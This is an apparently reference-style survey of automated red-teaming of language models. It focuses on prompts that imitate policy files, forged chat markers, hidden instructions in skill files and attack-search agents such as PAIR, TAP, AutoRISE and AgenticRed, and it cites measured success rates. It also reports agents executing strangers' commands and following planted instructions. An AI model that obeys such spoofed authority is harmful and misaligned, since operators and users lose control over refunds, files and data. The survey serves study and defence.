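# Automated red-teaming agents and detectors for prompts that imitate policy in deployed language models

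## What automated red-teaming tests and how success is counted

Automated red-teaming uses AI systems to attack other AI systems so that developers find failures before outsiders do. The term comes from military exercises and computer security, where a red team plays the enemy. In automated red-teaming, the attacker is usually a language model. It writes inputs for the target, a second language model, then reads the responses and tries again.

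One failure these attackers look for is a target model obeying text because it looks official. The text may resemble a company policy, a configuration file or a message from an administrator, but a stranger typed it. Developers respond by training models to disregard such text and by adding detectors, which are separate components that flag or block suspect inputs, outputs or actions. Models' vulnerability to this kind of text is related to how companies deploy them.

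### The parts of a deployed model

As a hypothetical example, an online shop has an assistant that answers customers. The assistant runs on a language model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which trained the model first on a large amount of text and then to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The shop adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that customers normally never see. In this example, the instructions are to answer questions about orders, give refunds of up to 20 dollars, and pass larger refunds to staff. Customers then type their messages. If the assistant looks up an order or opens a product page, the software adds the result, called a tool result, to the conversation as well.

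The shop may also run filters outside the model, which can stop a reply or an action even after the model has complied. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes one such package, LlamaFirewall. One of its components looks for jailbreaks, another checks an agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has been hijacked, and a third checks the code the model writes.

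The shop's programmers see these messages as different things, but the software joins them into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model reads it from beginning to end. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that special tokens separate one type of message from the next. In the usual design, those markers are the only sign of where a passage came from. The application sets them, so a customer cannot move a message to a higher rank. But a customer can write ordinary text that resembles a higher-ranking message, and the model may treat it as one.

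A conventional operating system keeps a privileged mode for its own code, and an ordinary program cannot enter that mode by describing itself as privileged. Wallace and colleagues compared the language models of 2024 to a machine that runs every instruction in privileged mode, whoever supplied it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still reports the common diagnosis that language models have no mechanism for telling instructions from data.

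### The instruction hierarchy

The main remedy so far is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that instructions from the application's builder should take priority over those from users, and users' instructions over those in web pages and other third-party content. A model trained this way still follows lower-ranked instructions that fit with the higher-ranked ones. It ignores those that conflict, or refuses if it has no way to proceed.

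OpenAI has since split the top rank in two, one part for itself and one for the developer of the application. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the order as system, developer, user, tool. (What most people call the system prompt, like the shop's, is a developer message in this scheme.) They also write the rule down as a procedure:

- Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and go down the ranks from the top.
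- The instructions at rank i permit some set of replies, Cᵢ. If that set overlaps with what the higher ranks have left open, keep the overlap: Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ.
- If there is no overlap, ignore the lower rank and keep what was there: Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

When a customer asks the shop's assistant to answer in Spanish, the set of allowed replies narrows to those in Spanish. A customer's demand for 200 dollars on the spot has no effect, because it asks for something outside that set.

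Read strictly, the formula discards every instruction at a given rank if any one of them conflicts. Guo and colleagues interpret it as discarding only the conflicting instructions, and an example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, does the same. In the example, a developer forbids free shipping and passes along a customer's preferences, to be used for style only. The preferences include a polite closing phrase and an order to grant any shipping discount. The correct reply refuses free shipping and includes the closing phrase. Omitting the phrase also counts as a violation.

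The ranking in that document has six levels. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System, developer and user instructions come next, followed by guidelines that context alone can override. Material with no authority, which includes tool results and quoted text, comes last. OpenAI published a new version on October 29, 2026, organised around five values. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

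Models are trained to follow this ranking, but they sometimes fail to. Guo and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini against attacks that human testers adapted to it, and measured robustness of 63.8% before their extra training and 88.2% after it. This is a large gain, but the model still failed in roughly one case in eight. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) adds that current models perform unsatisfactorily when whole goals conflict with each other, as opposed to when a goal conflicts with a constraint on it.

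### Text that imitates policy

The procedure above only works if the model correctly identifies the rank each instruction came from. A structured-policy exploit is an input that imitates a policy, configuration file or other official instruction so that the model assigns it a higher rank than it should have.

Suppose a customer of the invented shop tries to get 200 dollars back by sending a block of labels and values instead of an argument. The block is headed "refund settings" and lists the automatic refund limit as 500 dollars and staff approval as off. No part of the shop's software reads this block, and it has only the authority of a customer's message. If the assistant pays out anyway, the exploit has worked.

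Under OpenAI's rules, the customer's block of imitation settings should have even less authority than a plain request from the same customer. OpenAI gives no default authority to text in YAML, JSON or XML, three common formats for settings and data, and advises developers to wrap untrusted material in them. But real configuration files do sometimes carry authority. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature generally wants it to follow the project's README or AGENTS file, and OpenAI treats that as implicit permission. The model has to judge from context. An AGENTS file in the working directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. Because appearance is weak evidence of authority, a detector that blocked everything resembling a settings file would block a lot of legitimate work.

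The field has no settled name for this class of attack, so results about it are hard to collect. Guo and colleagues use "Impersonation" for a test in which the attacker inserts a fake system message that gives the attacker authority. Other studies put similar inputs under broader headings, usually "jailbreak" or "prompt injection". A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its provider's rules forbid. A prompt injection gets a model to follow instructions that its developer or user did not authorise. The injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when it is in a web page, file or tool result.

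The same imitation can serve as a direct injection, an indirect injection or a jailbreak. The refund block is a direct injection, since it overrides the shop's rule. It becomes an indirect injection if an attacker puts it in a product review that the assistant reads during a lookup. If the fake settings claimed to switch off the provider's content rules, it would be a jailbreak. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) classes both injections and jailbreaks as failures of the instruction hierarchy whenever they produce behaviour that conflicts with a higher-priority instruction.

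### The red-teaming loop

An automated test of the shop's assistant would begin with a goal, such as getting a refund above 20 dollars without staff approval. The attacker writes a message, and the target replies and may also take an action. A judge, which may be a model or a fixed rule, decides whether the goal was met. The attacker receives the verdict, often with the target's reply, and uses it to write the next attempt. The run stops when an attempt succeeds or the query budget, the permitted number of tries, runs out.

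Guo and colleagues built a loop of this kind to produce training material. Their attacker is a language model without safety guardrails. It receives the higher-ranking instructions, writes a message that conflicts with them and submits it to a tool. The tool runs the message against the target, scores the reply with a short Python program and returns pass or fail with some diagnostics. The attacker revises the message until it stops or exhausts its budget, and the target then trains on the final version. The attacker retains nothing from one run to the next, but its attacks get harder over time because the feedback comes from a target that keeps improving.

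The measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their training tasks because no simple program can grade them objectively. Even in the refund case, a judge could read the assistant's reply or check the shop's payment records, and the two methods will give different results when the assistant promises money it has no means to send. Judges also make mistakes, which affect every success rate based on their decisions.

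The loop is only part of a professional exercise. In October 2026, the software-security foundation OWASP published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, which sets out eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance through exploitation to reporting and repair.

### Two attack success rates

Studies report their results as an attack success rate, which they calculate either per attempt or per test case. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The per-case rate is the share of test cases with at least one success, where a test case is one goal or scenario that the attacker may try many times.

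If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of ten test cases and the judge counts eight successes, the rate per attempt is 8%. The rate per test case is 10% if all eight successes came from one case, but 80% if they came from eight different cases. A reader who sees only the 8% can't tell whether the assistant has one serious weakness or fails in most test cases when an attacker keeps trying.

The number of attempts allowed per test case matters just as much, and a success rate per test case means little without it. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 8%, ten attempts give 57% and fifty give over 98%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from feedback and some cases are harder than others, so the formula does not reliably convert between published per-attempt and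 per-case rates.

Stopping rules also change the success rates. Suppose the attacker who broke eight cases had stopped each one at its first success, on the fifth try, and used all ten tries on the other two. The total would be 60 attempts instead of 100. The rate per attempt would rise to 13%, even though the assistant would be no weaker and the rate per test case would stay at 80%.

Srivastava and colleagues define the rate per attempt, as failed responses divided by total probes. They warn that it varies from session to session, so a usable figure needs repeated runs. They also point out that the probes have to suit the application. Testing a bank's chatbot with questions unrelated to banking does little to measure the bank's risk.

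### From hand testing to automated attackers

For years people red-teamed models by hand, writing test questions or templates, trying them and reading the answers. This was slow and missed failures. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse and still had to take it down in 2016, after users got it to send racist tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

In February 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) took the step of using one language model to attack another. It used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to write questions for a chatbot built on Gopher. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive text, judged the replies. It classified 18,444 replies to half a million questions as offensive, a rate of 3.7%. Each question went to the chatbot once, so the two success rates are the same here.

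Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for replies that the judge scored as offensive. The best version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because it kept repeating one approach that worked. A high success rate can therefore mean that an attacker found one weakness thousands of times. A stronger penalty for diverging from the original model made the attacker less repetitive but also less successful, with both measures near those of paid human adversaries. The researchers presented the method as a complement to manual testing and noted that a flawed judge could miss whole kinds of failure.

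Manual red-teaming continued alongside automated work. In September 2022, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released 38,961 red-team attacks from Anthropic's testing in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the three other types they tested showed no such trend.

Since 2022, automated attackers have changed mostly in the feedback they receive. The simplest attacker that year wrote its questions in bulk and never saw a reply, and even the trained one learned only through updates to its weights. By 2024, Wallace and colleagues were training an attacker to plant instructions in search results, with a reward for confusing the target. The attacker in *IH-Challenge* reads the result of each attempt against its particular target before it writes the next. Red-teaming agents extend this approach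 by planning across many attempts.

### Kinds of study

Studies of these agents and of detectors differ a good deal in what they can establish. Case reports, such as the first public report of prompts resembling policy files, document that an attack worked on particular models at a particular time, but they don't show how often it works. Benchmark experiments compare several models or defences on the same tests, though a defence can do well on a fixed set of attacks and badly on new ones. Adaptive tests address this by letting the attacker study the defence first. A successful attack then proves a weakness, but a defence that holds may still have one that this attacker lacked the ideas or budget to find. Mathematical proofs can rule out a perfect detector of some type whatever the attacker does, provided that real systems meet the assumptions. Field campaigns attack live products with all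 their filters running, usually with little view of what happens inside. Some studies compare what people and machines find when they attack the same targets. A few examine the measurements themselves, by checking judges against human verdicts or recounting the same results under different rules.

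## Prompts written to look like policy files: first report and repeat tests

HiddenLayer, a company that sells tools for detecting attacks on AI systems, published the first report of prompts that imitate policy files in April 2025. *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) named the technique Policy Puppetry and reported that a single prompt could get all the major models to produce content their providers forbid.

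HiddenLayer listed 21 models as affected, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Meta's Llama 4. Three of the 21 failed only after the researchers adjusted the prompt. The report gives no trial counts or success rates, so a listed model may have failed on every try or on one try in fifty. The technique also combined the policy format with role-play, and without separate success rates for each, it is unclear how much the policy format contributed.

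SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* relayed HiddenLayer's view that models cannot monitor themselves for dangerous content and need additional security tools. HiddenLayer had a commercial interest in that conclusion. That doesn't make the finding wrong, and other researchers could try the template because HiddenLayer published it.

### The published template on five other models

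In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) tested the template as a baseline that October, using 1,883 harmful requests from five public test sets. Their targets included OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. On the smaller model, the template succeeded on 28.5% of requests in HarmBench and on 1.4% to 6.3% in the other four test sets. On the larger one, it succeeded on 28.9% in HarmBench and on 2.8% to 10.9% in AdvBench, CatQA and JBB-Behaviors. They write that the template's success rate was below 10% on these models, but their HarmBench figures contradict this.

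Even the low success rates may overstate the harm. Each rate is an average over four judges, one of which only searches the reply for refusal phrases. That judge would count a reply as a success if it followed the template but contained nothing dangerous. When five people rated a small sample of gpt-oss-20b's replies to JBB-Behaviors requests, the replies to prompts using the template averaged zero for harmfulness, although the template's success rate on that test set was 6.3%.

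Three other open models did worse, with figures of 16% to 24% on Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 22% to 33% on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and 38% to 41% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The table's caption describes these figures as average harm scores, but the text describes them as success rates, so their meaning is unclear. Average harm scores this high would be worse for the models than equal success rates. A harm score cannot exceed 1, so an average of 0.4 means that at least 40% of the replies scored above zero.

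OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to reason about safety policies before they answer, which may explain part of the gap. The template had also been public for months before those models came out, so OpenAI could have trained against it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### An agent that dismissed fake administrator tags

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) described a similar attack that failed. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break a small group of AI agents that ran around the clock, with email accounts, chat channels and control of their own virtual machines. One researcher sent an agent he or she had no authority over fake configuration commands and administrator tags meant to switch off its safety rules. Some messages added role-play, as Policy Puppetry had. The agent refused more than 14 variations, replying at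 one point that "fake authority tags don't grant authority".

Fourteen failures do not rule out an attack that sometimes works. Even if the attempts had been independent, an attack that works 19% of the time would fail 14 times in a row about once in twenty. These attempts were variations on one idea from one person, which makes them weaker evidence than independent attempts would be. Shapira and colleagues warn that a failed attempt does not show that an attack is impossible. They had seen several researchers try and fail to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded.

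The refusals also don't show that the agent could tell real authority from fake, because it would probably have refused these requests from anyone. Shapira and colleagues suggest that it responded to the meaning of the requests, not to their formatting or claimed authority. This fits other cases in the study, where agents ran file commands for strangers who claimed no authority, provided the request did not look overtly harmful.

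That matters for an attack like the fake refund settings in the online shop. A 200-dollar refund doesn't look harmful. It is wrong only because the customer has no right to approve it, so an agent that screens requests for harmful content would let it through.

### Instructions hidden in skill files

*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested many requests whose legitimacy depends on who has approved them. The benchmark uses skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that a user installs to teach an agent a task such as editing presentations. The agent's software puts each skill's name and short description into the system prompt, and the agent opens the full file when needed. Strangers write many of these files. An agent can't protect itself by ignoring all third-party instructions, because that would make skills useless.

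The benchmark contains 202 pairs, each combining a hidden instruction with an ordinary task, across 23 skills. In 76 pairs the instruction is plainly destructive, such as deleting the user's files. In the other 126, whether it is harmful depends on context. For example, an instruction to copy every edited document to an outside server could be theft or a routine backup, depending on the company. To settle which it is, the researchers add a policy to the system prompt that either approves or forbids the action. The approval is genuine, so an agent that acts on it is behaving correctly.

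With no policy in place, agents carried out the context-dependent instructions in between 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of cases. A policy forbidding the action generally lowered the rate but did not stop the attacks. For the plainly destructive instructions, single-run success ranged from 8.5% on Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Trying several positions in the file made attacks more likely to succeed against some models. Against GPT-5.2, 18.3% of single runs succeeded, while 38.9% of instructions succeeded at least once across five positions. These two figures come from different subsets and judges, so they give only a rough idea of the increase.

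In the benchmark's closest approximation of forged approval, the attacker also writes one sentence of the skill's description. Averaged over three models and all policy conditions, this raised the rate at which agents carried out the hidden instruction from 38.7% to 52.8%. (The paper's text gives a smaller gain, 10.6 points.) Where a policy forbade the action, the rate rose from 26.1% to 43.7%. Genuine approval did not raise the rate. Without the attacker's sentence, the same three models followed the instruction 46.8% of the time with no policy and 43.1% of the time when the real system prompt approved it. With the attacker's sentence and no policy, they followed it 64.5% of the time.

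The software actually places the attacker's sentence in the system prompt, which gives it an advantage over the fake refund settings. The experiment therefore measures what an attacker gains from a high-ranking position, and provides less evidence about text that only looks high-ranking.

### Why appearance can pass for authority

A model could identify the source of any passage simply by looking back to the last special token that opened a message and reading the role written next to it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, argue that ordinary training gives models little reason to learn this method. In training conversations, a user's message carries the user's marker and also reads like something a user would write, so a model that relies on style gets the same answers as one that relies on markers. Their answers differ only when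 an attacker writes text whose style doesn't match its marker.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how four open models represent roles internally. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for each role and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify each token's role. Because the text was the same for every role, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers. They then ran the probe on real user messages wrapped in the markers for tool results. If the markers determined how the models represent a passage, the probe should have classified these messages as tool results. Instead, it assigned an average probability of 76% to 88% to the user role, depending on the model.

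This misreading also predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues put the same command, to send out a private file, into web pages with 212 different framings and made 1,000 attempts. The success rate rose from 2% in the group of attempts where the command registered least as user text to 70% in the group where it registered most. This correlation doesn't establish that the misreading causes the obedience, since a framing could affect both separately. A second experiment is better evidence that style matters. Ye and colleagues wrote text that imitated a model's own reasoning, then had another model rephrase it to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

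These experiments imitated users and the model's own reasoning, so applying them to imitation policy files requires extrapolation. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested a closer case. They gave 14 open models conflicting but harmless instructions, such as different names for the same output file, and varied how each instruction was delivered. One instruction carried a label presenting it as the operator's policy. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model followed the labelled instruction 6 to 49 percentage points less often when it came first in the real system message than when it came first in a user's message. An attacker imitating a policy in those tasks would therefore have lost nothing by placing it in a user's message instead of the system message.

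Labels can also sway models on questions of fact. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) found that models generally agreed more with a wrong answer as the cue supporting it strengthened from a hedged suggestion to a "verified source". In most of the models, a source's endorsement had more effect than the user's.

### Forged chat formatting

An attacker can also imitate the markers that separate messages. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of prompt injections, groups this technique with plain-text role labels as "Structural Spoofing" because both rely on the authority of the conversation's format.

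Edelman and colleagues tested commercial models by placing a forged user message, with typed imitations of the markers, inside a tool result. They compared how often each model carried out a malicious request in the forged message with how often it did so when the real user asked, since a model may refuse some requests from anyone. The tasks came from the workspace part of AgentDojo, a standard test environment for prompt injection.

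| Model | Real user asks | Forged user message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

In four of the six models, the forgery worked nearly as well as a real user message. The set-up favoured the attacker, who could insert any text into the tool result without filtering. A finished product might remove or alter the imitation markers before the model reads them, so the table's results apply only to the models themselves.

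Further tests separated the forged markers from the style of the message, and models differed in which fooled them. Forged markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading style hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite tendency. Edelman and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist one kind of cue at a time. It learned to resist new examples of that kind, but the training helped very little against the other.

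*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that a common package for open models converts a marker typed by an attacker inside a tool result into the genuine special token. The operator can have the same characters converted into ordinary tokens instead. Zhan and colleagues tested identical forged text with both conversions and controlled for the extra tokens that the second one adds. Attack success was 39 to 66 percentage points lower with ordinary tokens on three of four model families. On Llama-3.1, for instance, the success rate of one type of attack fell from 98% to 40%.

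The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, lost 8 points at most. It could still recognise the forged message by reasoning about its text, and when the researchers suppressed its reasoning, the gap grew to 50 points. Zhan and colleagues also compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Each tuned version responded more strongly to the genuine token. So style cannot be the whole explanation, because models also learn to give the real markers weight, even though they accept substitutes.

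### From a case to a rate

HiddenLayer's report showed that the failure existed in the models of early 2025, but not how common it was. Chen and colleagues measured the same template's success rates on five models, none of which are on HiddenLayer's list, so the two studies cannot show whether any particular model improved.

To learn whether a failure persists, testers have to repeat the test on later versions of the same model, using new prompts as well as the original. A developer can train a model to refuse one published template without fixing the weakness behind it. Edelman and colleagues trained a Qwen model not to be misled by style, but it could still mistake a forged message for a real one when the forgery used the model's own chat format.

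## Benchmark experiments with agents that search for attacks

Testing with a published template such as Policy Puppetry covers only one fixed prompt, while an agent that searches for attacks keeps producing new ones. Most experiments with such agents count jailbreaks of any kind, and few measure structured-policy exploits separately. The results are still relevant to these exploits because agents that can choose their own methods often claim authority they lack.

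### PAIR and TAP

Much of the later work builds on two algorithms from 2023. Both are black-box methods, which means they only need to send prompts to the target and read its replies. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which rewrites one prompt in a loop:

1. The attacker model receives a goal and writes a prompt.
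2. The target answers that prompt without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. A judge decides whether the answer meets the goal. If it does, the search stops.
4. If it doesn't, the attacker adds the prompt, the answer and the verdict to its history, considers what to improve, and writes the next prompt.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations for each goal, with at most three attempts in each. They chose many short conversations because most successes came on the first or second attempt. In conversations of more than 50 attempts, the attacker tended to get stuck repeating itself.

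The attacker could use three styles of persuasion: role-play, logical argument and the endorsement of an authority. Role-play alone produced 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks on Vicuna, one of the targets, and authority was typically the weakest style. Citing an authority is different from forging a policy, but Policy Puppetry combined its policy format with role-play, so this result is another reason to ask which part made that attack succeed.

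Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR into TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which develops many prompts at once. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes b variations of every prompt it has kept.
2. An evaluator model deletes variations that have drifted from the goal, before they cost a query.
3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as success and ends the search.
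4. If nothing succeeded, the w highest-scoring prompts go through to the next round.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, a standard method that keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step.

Suppose the goal is to get a refund from the invented shop's assistant without staff approval. PAIR runs 30 conversations of three attempts each, so it can send at most 90 messages. TAP was set to write four new versions of each prompt it kept (b = 4), keep the best 10 after each round (w = 10) and stop after at most ten rounds. It can send up to 4 messages in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the remaining eight, for a maximum of 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340. A search that succeeds early sends far fewer.

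Mehrotra and colleagues switched off parts of TAP to see what each contributed. They tested it against GPT-4-Turbo on 50 harmful requests and calculated the success rate per request.

| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without deleting off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Branching accounts for most of the success. Deleting off-topic prompts mainly saves queries, but it also prevents them from filling all ten places, which can otherwise push out useful prompts.

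These results are out of date because the targets were models from 2023 and early 2024. The algorithms are still used as components of newer tools and as baselines for newer attackers.

### AutoRISE: an agent that rewrites the attack program

PAIR and TAP change the prompts, but their designers fixed the rest of the procedure. In 2026, several groups let an AI agent rewrite the procedure as well. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, gave a coding agent a single Python file that generates jailbreak prompts. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, works in cycles:

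1. It reads the results of the last cycle and its own notes, and forms a hypothesis about why the attacks worked or failed.
2. It edits the file. It can adjust numbers, rewrite prompt templates or change the structure of the program.
3. A scoring harness, which the agent cannot edit, runs the program against the targets for 300 seconds. Three judge models from different companies vote on each reply.
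4. If the score went up, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

No model's weights change, unlike in attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The score is 0.6 times the success rate plus 0.1 times each of four measures of variety: how different the prompts are from each other, how new they are compared with recent cycles, how many harm categories they succeed on, and how many targets they succeed on. Raising the success rate by ten percentage points adds only 0.06, while variety can add up to 0.4. This discourages repeating one approach that works, as the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 did.

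The researchers at Microsoft ran AutoRISE twice and turned each run into a set of 200 prompts. They developed the Standard set against GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3, and the Frontier set against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which are harder to break. The two runs cost 116 dollars and took about 15 hours. They then sent both sets to 11 models from five families, along with existing collections of prompts. (The abstract counts seven collections, but the results cover eight.)

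The headline result is a gain of 17 points over the strongest baseline. It is an average over the five models that neither run had attacked during development. The Standard set succeeded on 40.0% of prompts, against 23.0% for the best single existing collection, JBDistill-Bench. The average hides large differences between the five models:

| Model | AutoRISE Standard | AutoRISE Frontier | Best existing collection for that model |
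|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 43.5% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.5% | 41.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0% | 40.5% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 44.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 8.5% | 1.4% |

An existing collection did better than the Standard set on Kimi-K2.5 and Grok 4. Much of the Standard set's 17-point gain comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which is closely related to one of the models the set was developed against. Without GPT-4.1-mini, its lead over JBDistill-Bench is 8.5 points. Gautam and colleagues also report gains of up to 16 points for the Frontier set on two well-defended models, but they developed the set against those same two models.

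The baselines were also weak because they were fixed prompts, sent unchanged. The comparison therefore does not show that AutoRISE searches better than PAIR, TAP or any other search method with the same budget.

A second experiment is better evidence for letting the agent edit the whole program. Gautam and colleagues compared three versions of the agent that started from the same program and ran for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1. The first could only adjust numbers, the second could also add prompt templates, and the third could change anything in the file. Over the last 13 cycles, their average success rates per attempt were 46%, 64% and 79%, respectively. The third version's advantage over the second was mainly steadier results, since their best single cycles reached 85% and 83%. The experiment tested only one target, which is an older model.

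### AgenticRed: evolving whole attack systems

*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther et al., 2026) introduced a related method in January, three months before AutoRISE. Its designer model, GPT-5, writes several complete attack systems in each generation instead of revising one program, and each system has its own arrangement of model calls, memory and feedback. The software tests every system on a small set of harmful requests, gives the best one a full evaluation, and adds it to an archive that GPT-5 reads before designing the next generation. The systems also receive a record of earlier prompts that failed or succeeded.

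The systems evolved against three small open models and reached success rates per test case of 96% on Llama-2-7B, 98% on Llama-3-8B and 100% on Qwen3-8B. The best system in the starting archive scored 46 percentage points lower on Llama-2-7B. During a search, each system can query the same judge that later grades it, so it could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Yuan and colleagues had five people rate 200 replies to check for this. The judge matched their majority verdict 88.5% of the time, but it wrongly counted a quarter of the harmless replies as jailbreaks.

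The evolved systems also worked on commercial models they had never attacked, with success rates of 100% on GPT-5.1, 88% on GPT-5.2 and 60% on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 is 48% in the results table but 44% in the text. X-Teaming, a rival method, scored higher on Sonnet 3.5 (67.9%) and about the same on Haiku 4.5 (47.5%). The figures for rival methods come from another paper, so the methods may not all have had the same query budget.

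### Agent Hacks Agents: keeping the reason an attack worked

AutoRISE and AgenticRed keep programs that worked. If a stored attack fails after an update, a tester cannot tell whether the developer fixed the weakness or the attack no longer fits the updated system. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) stores explanations, called vulnerability concepts, that later tests can contradict. Each concept states why an attack works, what condition makes it possible and what observation would refute the explanation.

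Their system writes the explanation before it writes the attack, so the result cannot influence the explanation. It then runs the attack in a sandbox, compares the target's actions with the explanation, and marks the explanation as confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. To enter the final collection, an explanation needs at least one successful attack and three confirmations. It must also satisfy (c + 1)/(n + 2) ≥ 0.6, where c is the number of confirmations and n the number of conclusive tests. An explanation with three confirmations therefore meets this threshold after four conclusive tests (0.67) but not after five (0.57).

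The targets were two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running three models in three test environments. On new tasks, with one attempt per task and no feedback, the stored concepts succeeded 47.0% of the time. The best competing method, the attack program that AutoRISE evolved for the same test, succeeded 32.8% of the time.

Part of the concept system's lead over the other rivals came from stronger models. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while those rivals wrote their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. When Mao and colleagues ran their system on Qwen-3.7-Max against one target model, it tied with the best rival in one environment and led by about 11 points and 1 point in the others. They left AutoRISE out of this check because its coding agent already ran on the stronger model. In the DTap environment, the attacks published with the benchmark, which required no search, did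 slightly better than the concepts.

The explanations are more relevant to fake policies. The system found 117 concepts in eight families. The largest family, with 29 concepts, was claimed authorisation, which appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations of agent, model and environment. In one concept, the target accepts a claim of ownership instead of checking credentials, provided that nothing else checks whether the action is allowed. Eight tests confirmed this and none refuted it. The shop's customer exploits the same weakness with a block of refund settings. Claimed authority is a common weakness in these agents but not a dependable one, since about a fifth of the conclusive tests across the family went against the explanation being tested, the highest share of any family.

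Naming the condition also suggests a repair, such as checking authorisation before any privileged action. In one environment, a set of these repairs cut the attack success rate by an average of 41 percentage points, to 37% on Claude Code and 33% on Codex. The researchers replayed existing attacks, so the test does not show how well the repairs would work against an attacker who knew about them.

### Agents that assemble existing tools

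Some agents make known attacks easier to run rather than inventing new ones. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes one from Dreadnode, a security company. An operator types a goal in plain language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods (including PAIR and TAP), more than 450 ways of transforming a prompt and more than 130 automatic scorers. It then writes a script, runs it and produces a report. The operator can ask for changes in the same conversation, such as trying another method on the same target.

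In the company's case study, the agent attacked Meta's Llama Scout with 68 harmful goals, three attack methods and five prompt treatments. It ran 674 attacks in about three hours without anyone writing code. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%, which matches 573 findings divided by 674 attacks. But only 401 attacks, or 59.5%, ended in a full jailbreak, and another 20 in partial compliance. If each attack produced at most one finding, at least 152 of the 573 findings came from attacks that the study classed as refusals. The study also rated exactly 152 findings low in severity.

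Kimi K2 served as both attacker and judge, which adds to the doubt about the 85%. The case study does show that one operator can launch hundreds of attacks in an afternoon. The paper's claim that the agent turns weeks of work into hours has less support, because nobody timed experts on the same task or compared their choice of attacks with the agent's.

RedCodeAgent (2025) red-teams coding agents. It picks and combines known jailbreak tools, stores the combinations that worked, and runs the target's code in a sandbox to check whether it does damage.

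### Whether the agents discover new attacks

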